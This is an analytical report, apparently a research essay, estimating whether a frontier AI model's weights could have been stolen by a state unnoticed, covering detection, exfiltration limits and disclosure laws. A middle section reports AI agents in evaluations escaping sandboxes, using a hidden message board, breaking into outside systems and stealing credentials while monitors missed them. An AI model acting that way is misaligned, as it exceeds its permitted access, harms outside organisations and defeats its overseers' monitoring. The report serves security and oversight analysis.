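Serving or releasing the model would reveal the theft. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train its model to give a hidden response to a secret phrase, then type the phrase into any suspicious service to see whether the response appears. He thinks hacktivists might publish weights on principle but a state probably would not, because it would be "diplomatically costly" for the world to know that the state had stolen a frontier model from the United States.

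A thief that is exposed could also lose its chance to steal the next model. Banerjee suggests that attackers might get only "one chance", because the labs would tighten their security after a theft, but he immediately doubts this, since security is hard and there may be many chances. The number of chances a service expects affects both *a* and secrecy. A service that expects only one has reason to wait for an exceptional model and then hide the theft very carefully. If it expects many, it has little reason to wait, so an attempt by now is more likely, and exposure would do it less harm. It would still prefer to stay hidden, because even a developer that is easy to rob may become harder to rob once it learns of the theft.

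### When states reveal secret operations

Political scientists who study secrecy have reached similar conclusions from other cases. In *Attribution and Secrecy in Cyberspace*, Poznansky and Perkoski (2016) argue that nearly every cyber operation must be hidden while it is under way, but that hiding who was behind it afterwards is a political choice. They expect an attacker to claim credit mainly when it wants to change the victim's behaviour. Espionage and intellectual property theft, which copying weights closely resembles, succeed whether or not the victim does anything, so claiming responsibility would endanger the spy's access and bring no benefit. UConn Today's *Claiming Credit for Cyberattacks* (2018) described their later journal article as one of the first studies of voluntary claims, so the evidence for the theory is still thin, although its logic is hard to fault for theft.

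A state may also stay silent to avoid escalation. In *Secret Wars*, Austin Carson argues that states often intervene secretly in wars to stop the fighting from spreading, because open involvement would lead hawks on the other side to demand retaliation. Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones in the Korean War, and Washington found out but kept the secret too, as Winter-Levy recounts in *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (2019). According to one reviewer in Goddard's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020), Carson's theory correctly explained 12 of the 16 interventions he examined.

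Those were shooting wars, and Winter-Levy notes that Carson wrote little about cyberspace. Fear of escalation is probably a weaker motive for a state that has copied a file than for one whose pilots are shooting down aircraft. It still matters, because a publicly known theft of America's most advanced model could force a president to respond when both governments would rather negotiate. The roundtable also discusses a simpler explanation, that states hide operations because secrecy helps the operations succeed. That may be enough to explain why a state would stay silent about stealing weights.

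Political scientists can't study operations that stayed secret. Dan Reiter, another reviewer in Goddard's roundtable, warns that records of secret interventions may be thinnest for those that are recent, those that are small, and those by authoritarian governments. A theft of weights would probably be all three. Known cases of state espionage therefore tend to make states look more careless, or more willing to be noticed, than they are.

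Even if a theft were exposed, the state responsible would not confess. China denied taking the records of millions of US federal employees from the Office of Personnel Management in 2014 and 2015. It also dismissed the distillation accusations of September 2026 shortly before planned talks, as ABC News reported in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Axelrod and Iliev observe that denials of espionage have long been a "polite fiction". A state would deny a theft whether it was guilty or innocent, so outsiders can learn almost nothing from a denial.

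### States that might want the theft known

A state might disclose a theft for the sake of deterrence. A government that feared an American lead in AI might want Washington to know that it had the same model. This motive would fit a major power such as China or Russia, but neither would need to tell the public. Poznansky and Perkoski point out that an attacker can identify itself privately to its victim, which lets the victim give way without losing face. A state could also demonstrate what the model can do without saying where it got it.

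A state might instead want to humiliate the developer or the United States. This makes most sense for an isolated government with no AI industry to protect and little trade left to lose, such as North Korea. In 2014 a group calling itself the Guardians of Peace broke into Sony Pictures and demanded that the company cancel a comedy about North Korea's leader. Many people suspected the North Korean government, which denied involvement. If a similar front group published a frontier model's weights, the public would learn of the theft immediately but might wait a long time for proof that a state was behind it.

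North Korea also steals for money. According to CrowdStrike, a single North Korean group was behind 47% of the state-sponsored intrusions that operators carried out by hand against technology companies. Its members take remote jobs under false identities, mainly to earn money for the regime. A group like that might try to sell stolen weights back to the developer, who would then at least know about the theft.

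The states with the most to gain from a frontier model therefore have the strongest reasons to hide a theft. Those that might advertise one are generally poorer and more isolated, and would find it harder to run the model at scale. Some of them have very good hackers, though, so one could still steal a model and announce it.

### Why criminals are easier to see

Criminals usually have to tell somebody what they have taken to make money from it. Extortionists named 572 technology organisations in one year on the websites where they threaten to publish stolen data, according to CrowdStrike, and brokers advertised access to 277 technology companies. One group claimed to have taken 570 gigabytes from a software company's private code repositories, though it may have exaggerated.

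Criminals are also less likely than spies to wait. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, a thief whose payoff is the same every year should use its access as soon and for as long as possible. Stolen card numbers sell for about as much this year as next, but a spy may expect next year's AI model to be far more valuable.

The absence of a known theft is much better evidence that developers can resist criminals than that they can resist states. Some criminals do stay quiet, since thieves who want money work best unseen, as Poznansky and Perkoski note, because they can then reuse the same method. An extortion victim who pays quickly may also never appear on a leak site. Suppose that criminals have almost certainly tried to take frontier weights (*a* = 0.95) and that the public would hear of a success 70% of the time (*k* = 0.7). The likelihood ratio could then be as high as 3, which moderately supports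 the view that developers can stop criminals. That ratio doesn't apply to states, which have less reason to make a theft known and more ability to hide it.

### Estimating the chance of an attempt

The estimate of *a* has to come from motives, means and opportunities, which have changed from year to year, and not from the absence of known thefts. Someone who concludes from that absence that states can't have tried, and then uses the resulting low *a* in the formula for the likelihood ratio, has counted the same evidence twice.

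Each yearly figure below is a judgment of the chance that at least one state seriously tried to steal the weights of at least one frontier developer that year.

| Year | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 2024 | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 2025 | 10% | 25% | 45% |
| 2026, to early December | 25% | 45% | 70% |
| At least one attempt in the whole period, if the years are independent | 39% | 67% | 89% |

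The figures for 2023 and 2024 are low because models then were of limited use to a spy agency and, if Aschenbrenner was right, China was not yet making its full effort. They rise in 2025, when a Chinese state-supported group was already using Claude for hacking, and again in 2026, after Anthropic judged a model's hacking abilities too dangerous for general release. The low column assumes that distillation satisfies most of the demand, or that states are saving their access for later. The high column assumes that several capable intelligence services have reached the same conclusion as Chen and that at least one of them has acted on it.

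A state that tried in 2025 is more likely than others to have tried again in 2026, so the chance of at least one attempt in the whole period is lower than it would be if the years were independent. A reasonable range for *a* is therefore 40 to 85%, with a central estimate of about 60%. A figure near zero would be hard to defend given what the weights are worth and how often states break into technology companies, as would one near 100%, because the public evidence is of distillation, misuse of accounts and general espionage, with no identified operation to copy weights.

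The estimate should be lower for any single leading developer, since a state might target only one or two. If each leading developer had a 50 to 75% chance of being among the targets of an attempt, *a* for one of them would be 20 to 64%. Defences also change, so an attempt on OpenAI in 2023 would be weak evidence of how well it could protect its weights today.

A state is even less likely to have attempted a top-priority operation, the kind that SL5 defences should stop. It can run only a few such operations a year, and its rarest tools are the most worth saving for a better model. A fairer range for the probability of such an attempt is 10 to 35%, with a central estimate of 20%. At 20%, the likelihood ratio could not exceed 1.25 even if every successful theft became public, compared with 2.5 at the 60% estimate for serious attempts in general.

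## Whether the developer would notice

If a state has copied a frontier model's weights, the developer is better placed than anyone else to find out, because the copying happened on machines it owns or rents. But it still has to notice the intruder, the data leaving, or some later sign that another party has the model. The quantity *d* is the chance that the developer would have recognised a successful theft by today.

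Because *d* covers only thefts that succeeded, it can be much lower than a security team's overall detection rate. Suppose that 100 intruders reach the weights. Alarms allow the team to stop 50 before they finish copying, and investigators later discover 15 of the other 50. The team has noticed 65 of the 100 intruders, but *d* is 30% (15 out of 50), since the intruders it stopped stole nothing. Good alarms mostly lower *s*, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the thieves who get past them tend to be the ones they are bad at detecting.

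### What could give a thief away

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists ten controls that protect the weights of the company's stronger models, mainly against non-state attackers. Anthropic describes only two as aids to detection: limits on how fast data can leave, and central logs that software scans for anomalies. The other eight are meant to block theft, but a blocked request can also serve as a warning if somebody reads the record of it.

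| Possible sign of a theft | Control that could reveal it | Why the sign might not appear |
|---|---|---|
| A large or odd flow of data to the outside | Limits on outbound data | The transfer stays within the limit |
| Unusual access to the weights | Central logs with automatic anomaly detection | The account belongs to someone who works with the weights |
| An access request with no good reason | Approval by a second employee | The second employee takes the request for routine work |
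| A login from an unknown device or network | Only approved company devices and networks work | The thief controls an approved device |
| Unfamiliar software | Employees' devices run only pre-approved programs | The thief uses programs that are already there |
| Somebody opens a decoy | Fake files or passwords that no employee needs | The thief never touches one |
| A warning from outside | None, since it depends on other people | Nobody outside knows |

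OpenAI is adding decoys ("deception-based tripwires") to its research systems, according to its August 2026 technical report. Anthropic's ten controls do not include them. Decoys cause few false alarms because an engineer who may open the real weights every day for good reasons has no honest reason to open a fake copy.

After enough false alarms, people stop taking alarms seriously. Anthropic's employees usually have to approve unfamiliar commands before the company's coding agents can run them. Anthropic admits that this check appears weak even against malicious commands with simple disguises, probably because the commands are almost never malicious and employees have grown careless. Employees may also start approving colleagues' requests for access to the weights out of habit.

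### How much time a limit on outbound data buys

Weights are unusually large, which helps the defender. Transferring two terabytes takes about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second, so a thief could finish overnight. At 10 megabits per second it takes about 18.5 days, which would give the security team much longer to notice.

How much this helps depends on how attentive the team is. If the team has a chance *p* of noticing the transfer on any one day, its chance of noticing before the transfer ends is 1 − (1 − p)^T, where *T* is the length of the transfer in days.

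| Speed | Time to move two terabytes | Chance of noticing in time if *p* is 1% | Chance of noticing in time if *p* is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 0.2% | 1% |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | 2% | 9% |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 17% | 61% |

The formula gives a slow transfer the same chance of being noticed on a given day as a fast one. In practice a fast transfer is easier to notice, so slowing the thief down helps less than the table indicates. But a limit also helps because any attempt to exceed it can trigger an alarm.

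Brown, Rivera and colleagues found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) that compression can shorten the time needed to move a model out, so a given limit on outbound data gives the developer less time to notice than the size of the weights implies. They recommend marking the weights with a hidden watermark, which would let a developer recognise its own model later, but only if it got hold of the thief's copy.

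Anthropic has gone further than limiting speed since its February report. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a security drive, begun in early April, that set the company's computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. The company also reduced how many people and automated accounts have standing access to systems that hold weights, and extended its monitoring of individual machines. These changes should have raised *d* for any theft from Anthropic's own clusters since the summer, but they can't help it discover an earlier theft for which it kept no records.

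### Thefts outside the developer's view

Some thefts would never cross the network the developer monitors. Anthropic's leading models also run on the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so working copies must be on those companies' machines. If a spy took a copy there, Anthropic might learn of it only if the cloud company noticed and told it. These companies have large security teams and may be better at detecting theft than a young AI developer, but each additional place that holds the weights also has to be monitored.

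Anthropic also supplies a version of Claude for national security work, which runs on Amazon's clouds for secret and top-secret material. Anthropic says it does not currently monitor use of the model there. Monitoring use is different from guarding the weights, and foreign spies would find those networks hard to enter. Still, Anthropic depends almost entirely on the US government and Amazon to discover a theft from those networks.

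A developer might also miss a theft by someone with physical access to the hardware. The thief may not need the company's network, in which case limits on outbound data and network logs would not reveal the theft. Anthropic includes physical attacks among the six types it plans for, but its published list of ten controls is almost entirely about logins, devices, software and networks.

Trusted insiders leave traces, but the traces look like ordinary work. A researcher who loads a model for a foreign intelligence service may generate the same log entry as one who loads it for an experiment. Two-person approval helps because the insider has to deceive or recruit a colleague. It helps less if the insider's job already includes regular access to machines that process the weights, and Anthropic says in its February report that its protections are not meant to stop such people.

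### How long state intruders stay hidden

There are no public figures on how often AI developers detect the theft of weights. The nearest substitute comes from Mandiant, a Google business that companies call in after a break-in. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers targeted attacks that its staff investigated in 2025. The median time between an intruder's entry and discovery was 14 days across all cases and 122 days in cases of cyber espionage. North Korean workers hired under false identities also went undiscovered for a median of 122 days.

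Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43% in 2024. Outsiders told them in 34%, and the attackers did so in the remaining 14%, usually because they wanted a ransom. A state that has stolen weights is unlikely to tell the victim, and without the cases that attackers announced, victims learned of about 40% of the discovered break-ins from outsiders. Victims who found the evidence themselves took about nine days, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, but that figure covers every type of attack, and criminals are usually easier to detect than spies.

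The BRICKSTORM campaign more closely resembles the theft of weights. BRICKSTORM is a hidden program that gives intruders lasting access to a network. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes break-ins at American technology companies, software services, outsourcing firms and law firms. Google attributes the break-ins to groups with suspected links to China. The intruders went undetected for 393 days on average. They preferred network devices that ordinary security software can't monitor, and in several cases downloaded the victims' code repositories.

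Many of these victims could not reconstruct what had happened even after they had found the intruder. Companies often keep logs for only 90 days, so the records of the first break-in had expired long before anyone looked. In several cases the intruders had removed their program, and investigators found it only in old backups. In another, the intruders planted a new copy after the victim had begun investigating, and set it to stay dormant for months. Kutscher (2026) adds in *M-Trends 2026* that the devices involved have little storage, so investigators struggle to confirm that an intruder was present or to work out how far it got.

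A developer might know that a state had been in its network without knowing whether the state had copied the weights. *d* therefore depends on both the chance of noticing the intruder and the chance of then establishing that it copied the weights. A company that keeps its logs for two years is much more likely to establish this than one that keeps them for three months.

The published figures also make detection look better than it is, because they include only intrusions that somebody eventually found. If investigators found 400 of 1,000 state intrusions after a median of 122 days and never found the other 600, the published median would still be 122 days.

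Even without this bias, the figures imply that many recent thefts would still be undiscovered. Suppose every intrusion is eventually discovered, with the same chance each day, and thefts were spread evenly over the first eleven months of 2026. If the median time to discovery were 122 days, the developer would have discovered about 55% of the thefts by early December. If the average were 393 days, as in the BRICKSTORM cases, it would have discovered about 33%. Assuming a constant daily chance also favors the developer, since a thief who copies the weights and leaves is harder to find than one who stays for a year.

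Frontier developers might do better than Mandiant's average client because they know that they are targets and can afford good security staff. Two terabytes leaving the network should also be easier to spot than a stolen mailbox. One victim's discovery can also help others find the same intruder. Google released a tool for finding BRICKSTORM along with its report, and several companies found the program by searching their backups in the way Google recommended. A state that used the same methods against many companies would risk one careful victim exposing all of those operations, so the best operations would probably use methods made for a single target.

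### What developers missed in 2026

In 2026 the leading developers' own AI models accidentally tested the developers' ability to detect security incidents. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that models under evaluation had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Two days later Anthropic began to check its own tests of hacking ability for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had entered the real systems of outside organisations, three in all. The earliest incidents dated from April.

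Neither of the two victims that Anthropic managed to contact by the end of July had noticed anything, although the models had not been subtle. One had scanned about 9,000 potential targets, and another had published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. In the most serious case, Claude took passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data.

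Anthropic started the review on a Thursday and had identified all three incidents by the end of Friday. Its logs already contained the evidence, but nobody had searched them for such incidents until another company's disclosure gave Anthropic a reason to. Similarly, a developer with full records might go years without checking them for a theft of weights, even though it might be able to find one in a day.

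Anthropic argued that its monitoring would reveal serious misbehavior by its models. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) asked, given what the company had missed, "are you sure you would notice?" His question is fair, though he overstated the failure, since Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs because a connection might have been possible, not because the internet was open in all of them. In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, US Representative Greg Casar (2026) similarly wrote that nothing in the company's answers suggested that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. He also asked whether anyone had collected the test environments' network logs, and whose job it was to read them.

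In August, Anthropic responded to the general criticism by saying that its internal security had not contributed to the incidents. A misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the internet connection open, so the models had no barrier to break through. Anthropic acknowledged that its security drive that spring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. For most of these evaluations, it had only run automated checks on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since added software that detects and blocks escape attempts as they happen and alerts a person.

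In a second failure at Anthropic, a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Nobody took any weights. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it learned through an outside tip in April 2026, when the route had been open for several weeks. This may be the same episode as the unauthorised access that Bloomberg reported that month.

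The same article describes a monitoring system that had been off for eleven months without Anthropic realising. A setting intended for internal use had disabled the safety filters and logging on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors talked to its models. Anthropic later searched the saved conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse, but concluded that "other, similar issues unknown to us" were now more likely. An absence of alerts about the weights could likewise mean either that nobody had touched them or that the monitoring was off.

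OpenAI's staff, by contrast, saw several warning signs. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using a message board that the agents had set up inside a tool for distributing software. The team also saw agents reach the internet when they were not allowed to. On 27 June on-call staff traced a security alert to agents using the same tool to move through the network. They decided that the test did not need to stop, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. On 5 July, after the tool had crashed, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI repaired the tool and, two days later, resumed the tests.

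The agents regained access to the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and made it public on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected its data. A new alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover that its own models were responsible.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. The company accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. It also says that its current monitoring, which uses software to read the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That is encouraging for detecting rogue AI agents, but it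 would not help against a human spy, who has no reason to write out a plan where OpenAI can read it.

Agents first reached the internet through OpenAI's software tool on 26 May. If they had begun sending out two terabytes that day at 10 megabits per second, the transfer would have taken 18.5 days and ended in mid-June, almost two weeks before the security tool's first alert. The agents were not trying to steal weights, and OpenAI might have reacted differently if they had been. But limiting the transfer rate helps only if the company notices and understands the problem before the transfer ends.

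### Test environments and stores of weights

These failures took place mostly in test environments and on contractor platforms, which developers may watch less closely than the machines that hold their weights. Anthropic's test systems had no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data, so they seemed to hold little worth guarding. Hacking tests also produce a lot of behaviour that would be alarming anywhere else, so it is hard to tell a real attack from a successful test. Developers run such tests many thousands of times, often on a partner's machines and with the usual safeguards deliberately switched off.

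A store of weights is easier to watch because few people need direct access to it, transfers of several terabytes to the outside should be rare, and the company knows that the contents are valuable. The April incidents don't show that Anthropic would have gone three months without noticing that a copy of its best model had left.

But developers copy weights from storage onto the many machines that answer customers, and researchers use them in experiments every day. The agents at OpenAI also got out of the test environment, and on 19 July they gained full administrator access to a research cluster. The human errors had little to do with testing, so staff who guard weights can make them too. One team did not pass on what it had seen, the people on call judged an alert harmless, and no one searched the logs until there was news from elsewhere.

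The 2026 intruders were also easier to catch than a state would be. The AI agents left messages for one another, crashed a service and stored stolen material in public places, all of which an intelligence service would avoid. Developers were slow to recognise these noisy intruders, but they were only watching those places loosely. Their slowness is therefore only limited evidence about whether they would notice a quiet intruder somewhere they watch closely. On balance, it is a reason to keep *d* below one half, but not to put it near zero.

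### An estimate, and how to measure it

The figures below are judgments. The second column gives the share of successful state thefts that would take each route. The other columns give the chance that the developer would have recognised such a theft by early December 2026.

| Route | Share of thefts | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in to the developer's own network | 60% | 15% | 35% | 64% |
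| Trusted insider | 20% | 10% | 25% | 45% |
| Cloud partner or supplier | 15% | 5% | 15% | 35% |
| Physical access | 5% | 2% | 10% | 25% |
| All routes (*d*) | 100% | 12% | 29% | 54% |

For a break-in, the central figure combines a 50% chance of noticing the intruder with a 70% chance of then establishing that the weights were taken. The 50% is set near the top of the range that Mandiant's and Google's dwell times imply for thefts in 2026, because weights are large and developers know they are targets. The low figure assumes that the most skilled spies behave as they did in the BRICKSTORM campaign and that many are never found. The high figure assumes that weights are much better protected than test environments.

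A reasonable range for *d* is therefore 10 to 55%, with a central estimate of 30%. The estimate should be lower for a theft in the autumn of 2026 than for one in 2024 because investigators have had less time. It is especially uncertain for thefts involving insiders, since there is almost no public evidence about them.

Developers could measure much of this instead of guessing. With the approval of a few executives, a trusted team would try to remove a decoy file as large as a real set of weights, without telling the security staff or the people who approve access. The company would record whether anyone noticed, how long it took, and whether investigators could later work out which file the team had taken. Mandiant already advises companies to time how quickly their staff detect simulated attacks. OpenAI is building automated probes that regularly check whether its controls work, though a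 working control doesn't guarantee that anyone will react to it.

To measure *d* rather than the staff's general alertness, the company should count only exercises in which the file got out. It should then leave the traces in its logs and see whether staff find them in a routine review months later. This would test the part of detection that failed at Anthropic between April and July, when nobody looked at the existing evidence.

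The company should also test every step from alarm to human decision. Anthropic reports that an AI system monitoring its internal coding agents caught 91% of 187 simulated sabotage attempts, all 37 in a second set, 98% of 46 in a third, and all five in a set made from edited real sessions. But the system produces around 10,000 warnings a week. A second AI model filters out the common false alarms, and a researcher reads summaries of the rest and about 20 full transcripts. Anthropic measured only how often the first system caught attempts, so the chance that a person would learn of an attack could be far below 91%.

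A handful of exercises would not measure the detection rate precisely. Anthropic's smallest set had five detections out of five, which is compatible with a system that misses 45% of attacks. If the staff detected 10 of 20 simulated thefts, the true rate could lie anywhere from about 27 to 73%, which is no narrower than the range above. A developer would need several dozen exercises, spread over different routes, to get a clearly narrower range. Hired testers are also less skilled than a state's best operators, so the rate at which the staff caught them would be closer to an upper limit for *d* than to an estimate of it.

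## Whether a detected theft would be made public

A developer that discovers a theft of its weights can keep it secret. *r* is the chance that the public would know by today about a theft the developer had recognised, because either the developer or a government it had told disclosed it. A confidential report to a regulator does not count, since it does not inform the public.

### What the laws require

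Several laws now make companies report security incidents, and three American states have written laws specifically for frontier developers. Most of these laws do not cover a theft of weights that has hurt nobody, and most of the reports they require are confidential.

| Law | Does theft of weights alone trigger it? | Who must tell whom | Deadline | Does the public learn of it? | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
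| California SB 53 | No, only if it results in death or injury | Frontier developers tell the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | No, apart from anonymised yearly totals from 2027 | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | No, same condition | Frontier developers tell an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No, apart from anonymised yearly totals from 2028 | January 2027 |
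| Illinois SB 315 | No, same condition | Frontier developers tell the emergency agency and the Attorney General | 72 hours | No, apart from anonymised yearly totals by 2029 | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Probably, for companies that signed the code | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models tell the EU's AI Office | 5 days | No publication required | August 2025 |
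| US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule | Yes, if it is material to investors | Listed companies tell investors | 4 business days after judging it material, with possible delays | Yes | December 2023 |
| US critical-infrastructure reporting law | Probably | Covered companies tell CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency | 72 hours | No, apart from anonymised summaries | When CISA's final rule takes effect |
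| Anthropic's June 2026 proposal | Yes | Large developers tell a government agency | 15 days | No | Not a law |

SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". The one that concerns weights is unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of the weights "that results in death or bodily injury" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). If a spy copies a model and runs it secretly without injuring anyone, the developer does not have to report the theft.

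A theft might fall under a different part of the definition if an AI agent carried it out. The law also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which can mean more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property when a frontier model commits a theft or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Property includes intangible property, so the theft could conceivably qualify if a state used an AI agent to steal a model worth several billion dollars. But the developer's lawyers could reasonably reply that copying a file does not deprive its owner of it, and that a spy agency would probably supervise the agent.

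Even if a developer had to report a theft, the report would stay confidential, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised information about incidents each year, but it must leave out anything that would compromise national security or a developer's cybersecurity. Because there are so few frontier developers, even a brief anonymised mention of stolen weights would reveal a lot, which gives the office a reason to omit it.

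SB 53 does prohibit a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer can therefore lawfully stay silent about a theft, but a false public assurance might break the law. A company's statement that it knows of no theft of its weights would be better evidence than its silence, although it could cover only thefts the company had noticed.

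New York's RAISE Act once had a broader trigger. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* describes a version under which the compromise or release of weights could be a safety incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, so a theft by a hostile state could have qualified before anyone was hurt. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment on 27 March 2026 that brought the act closer to California's law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now requires death or bodily injury. New York kept a much shorter reporting deadline than California, but the deadline doesn't apply to a theft that causes neither.

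Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* recounts that Illinois used the same definition when it became the third state with such a law in July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds a yearly outside audit from 2028, and large developers must publish the auditor's report. An auditor examining a company's internal controls could discover a theft. But the developer may redact the published report to protect national security or its own cybersecurity, and the full version is exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

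### The European code

European rules come closest to requiring developers to report a theft even if it causes no further harm. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious harm to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure, and does not mention stolen weights. The European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents does not clarify whether a theft by itself counts, because it covers only a separate duty for high-risk AI systems, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* points out.

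The code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, is more specific. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025. Its safety chapter, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives signatories five days to report "a serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights". The glossary's definition of exfiltration includes a transfer by "an unauthorised actor", so the requirement covers theft by people as well as models copying themselves.

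The code may not cover every theft, for two reasons. First, where the Act defines a term, its definition overrides the code's. Second, the deadline applies when the "involvement" of the developer's model led to the breach, which is a strange way to describe a spy copying the model from storage. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the code leaves open. Still, act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* puts the exfiltration of weights in the five-day category without that qualification, and a cautious signatory would probably report a theft.

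The AI Office would then receive detailed reports, none of which has to be public. The first must describe the chain of events and the victim, updates must follow at least every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

### When investors must be told

The SEC's rule is the only one of these laws that requires publication. A listed company must describe a cyber incident in a public filing within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company must make that decision without unreasonable delay. It does not have to name the attacker, and it can leave out technical details that would hinder its response. A company might therefore comply with the rule by reporting "unauthorised access to proprietary information", without disclosing that a state had stolen a model.

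A company could also argue that a theft was not material because it still has its model, its customers notice no interruption, and a state that uses its copy in secret takes no sales. Anthropic would struggle to sustain this argument if its best model were stolen, since its business is its models. Alphabet, Google's parent company, could make the argument more easily because it earns most of its money from advertising. Older cases suggest that companies do argue this. In 2014 US prosecutors accused five Chinese military officers of hacking American companies. Bloomberg reported that two of the victims, Alcoa and Allegheny Technologies, had not told investors about the thefts because they considered them immaterial.

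The rule lets a company delay disclosure if the US Attorney General finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The company can wait 30 days, then another 30, and then a further 60 in extraordinary national-security cases. Delays beyond these 120 days need a special order from the SEC. F5, which makes network equipment, went through this process in 2025. According to its filing, it learned on 9 August that a state's hackers had got into its systems, where they took some of its source code. The Justice Department approved a delay on 12 September, and F5 told the public on 15 October. The rule worked in that case, but the public learned of the state's theft 67 days after F5 discovered the breach.

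The rule has applied to Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft since December 2023, and it now also covers SpaceX and Anthropic. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, went public in June 2026 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 (Scripps News, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026), so by early December the rule had covered it for about two weeks. OpenAI is still private. In September it ruled out a 2026 listing (The National, *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks*, 2026), and it now expects to list in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026).

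Anthropic's listing does offer a little evidence about earlier thefts. A company selling shares must not mislead investors, and it can mislead them by describing a danger as hypothetical after it has happened. In 2024 the SEC fined the technology company Unisys $4 million, partly because Unisys had described cyber risks as hypothetical when it knew that hackers had taken gigabytes of its data. The general warning about theft of weights in Anthropic's October 2026 filing is uninformative, but Anthropic could not easily have left out a theft it knew about. The filing discloses none, which is modest evidence that by October Anthropic had not discovered a theft it considered material. This is not evidence about thefts that Anthropic had missed, or about thefts from OpenAI.

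### The critical-infrastructure law and Anthropic's proposal

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require covered companies to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours, once the agency's final rule takes effect. CISA published a draft rule in 2024 but missed the law's October 2025 deadline for the final version. The draft covers most larger companies in critical sectors, including information technology. It counts a substantial loss of confidentiality as a reportable incident, which should include the theft of model weights. The reports are exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and CISA would publish only anonymised summaries.

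The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), a proposal for federal rules published in June 2026, would correct the main omission in the state laws by making the unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights a critical safety incident whether or not anyone was hurt. A large developer would have to report a theft within 15 days of discovering it or of having facts that gave it a reasonable belief that one had occurred. The agency receiving the report would share it with other federal agencies and national laboratories. The reports would be exempt from public-records laws, however, so the government would learn much more about thefts without the public necessarily learning anything.

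Another part of the proposal might reveal a theft indirectly. Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, which should let readers reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk to the one they would reach with all the company's information. If a foreign state had a copy of a developer's best model without safeguards, the developer would find it hard to write such a report honestly without disclosing the theft. An outside evaluator would read the unredacted report and publish a review, including a judgment of whether the redactions were appropriate. However, the developer could redact information for national security reasons, and the evaluator could not reveal confidential national security information.

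If OpenAI had discovered a theft of weights in 2024, none of the laws in the table would have required it to tell the public, or even a regulator. The European duties began in August 2025 and those under SB 53 in January 2026, and those in New York and Illinois start in 2027. A private developer that discovered a theft between 2023 and 2025 would therefore have decided almost entirely for itself whether to announce it.

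### What a company would weigh

The legal penalties for concealing a theft are small next to what a developer could lose by disclosing it. In New York, a large developer that fails to report an incident faces a fine of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. Anthropic, by comparison, was worth $1.5 trillion when it began trading. The company has proposed penalties that grow with a developer's global revenue, which would be a stronger deterrent.

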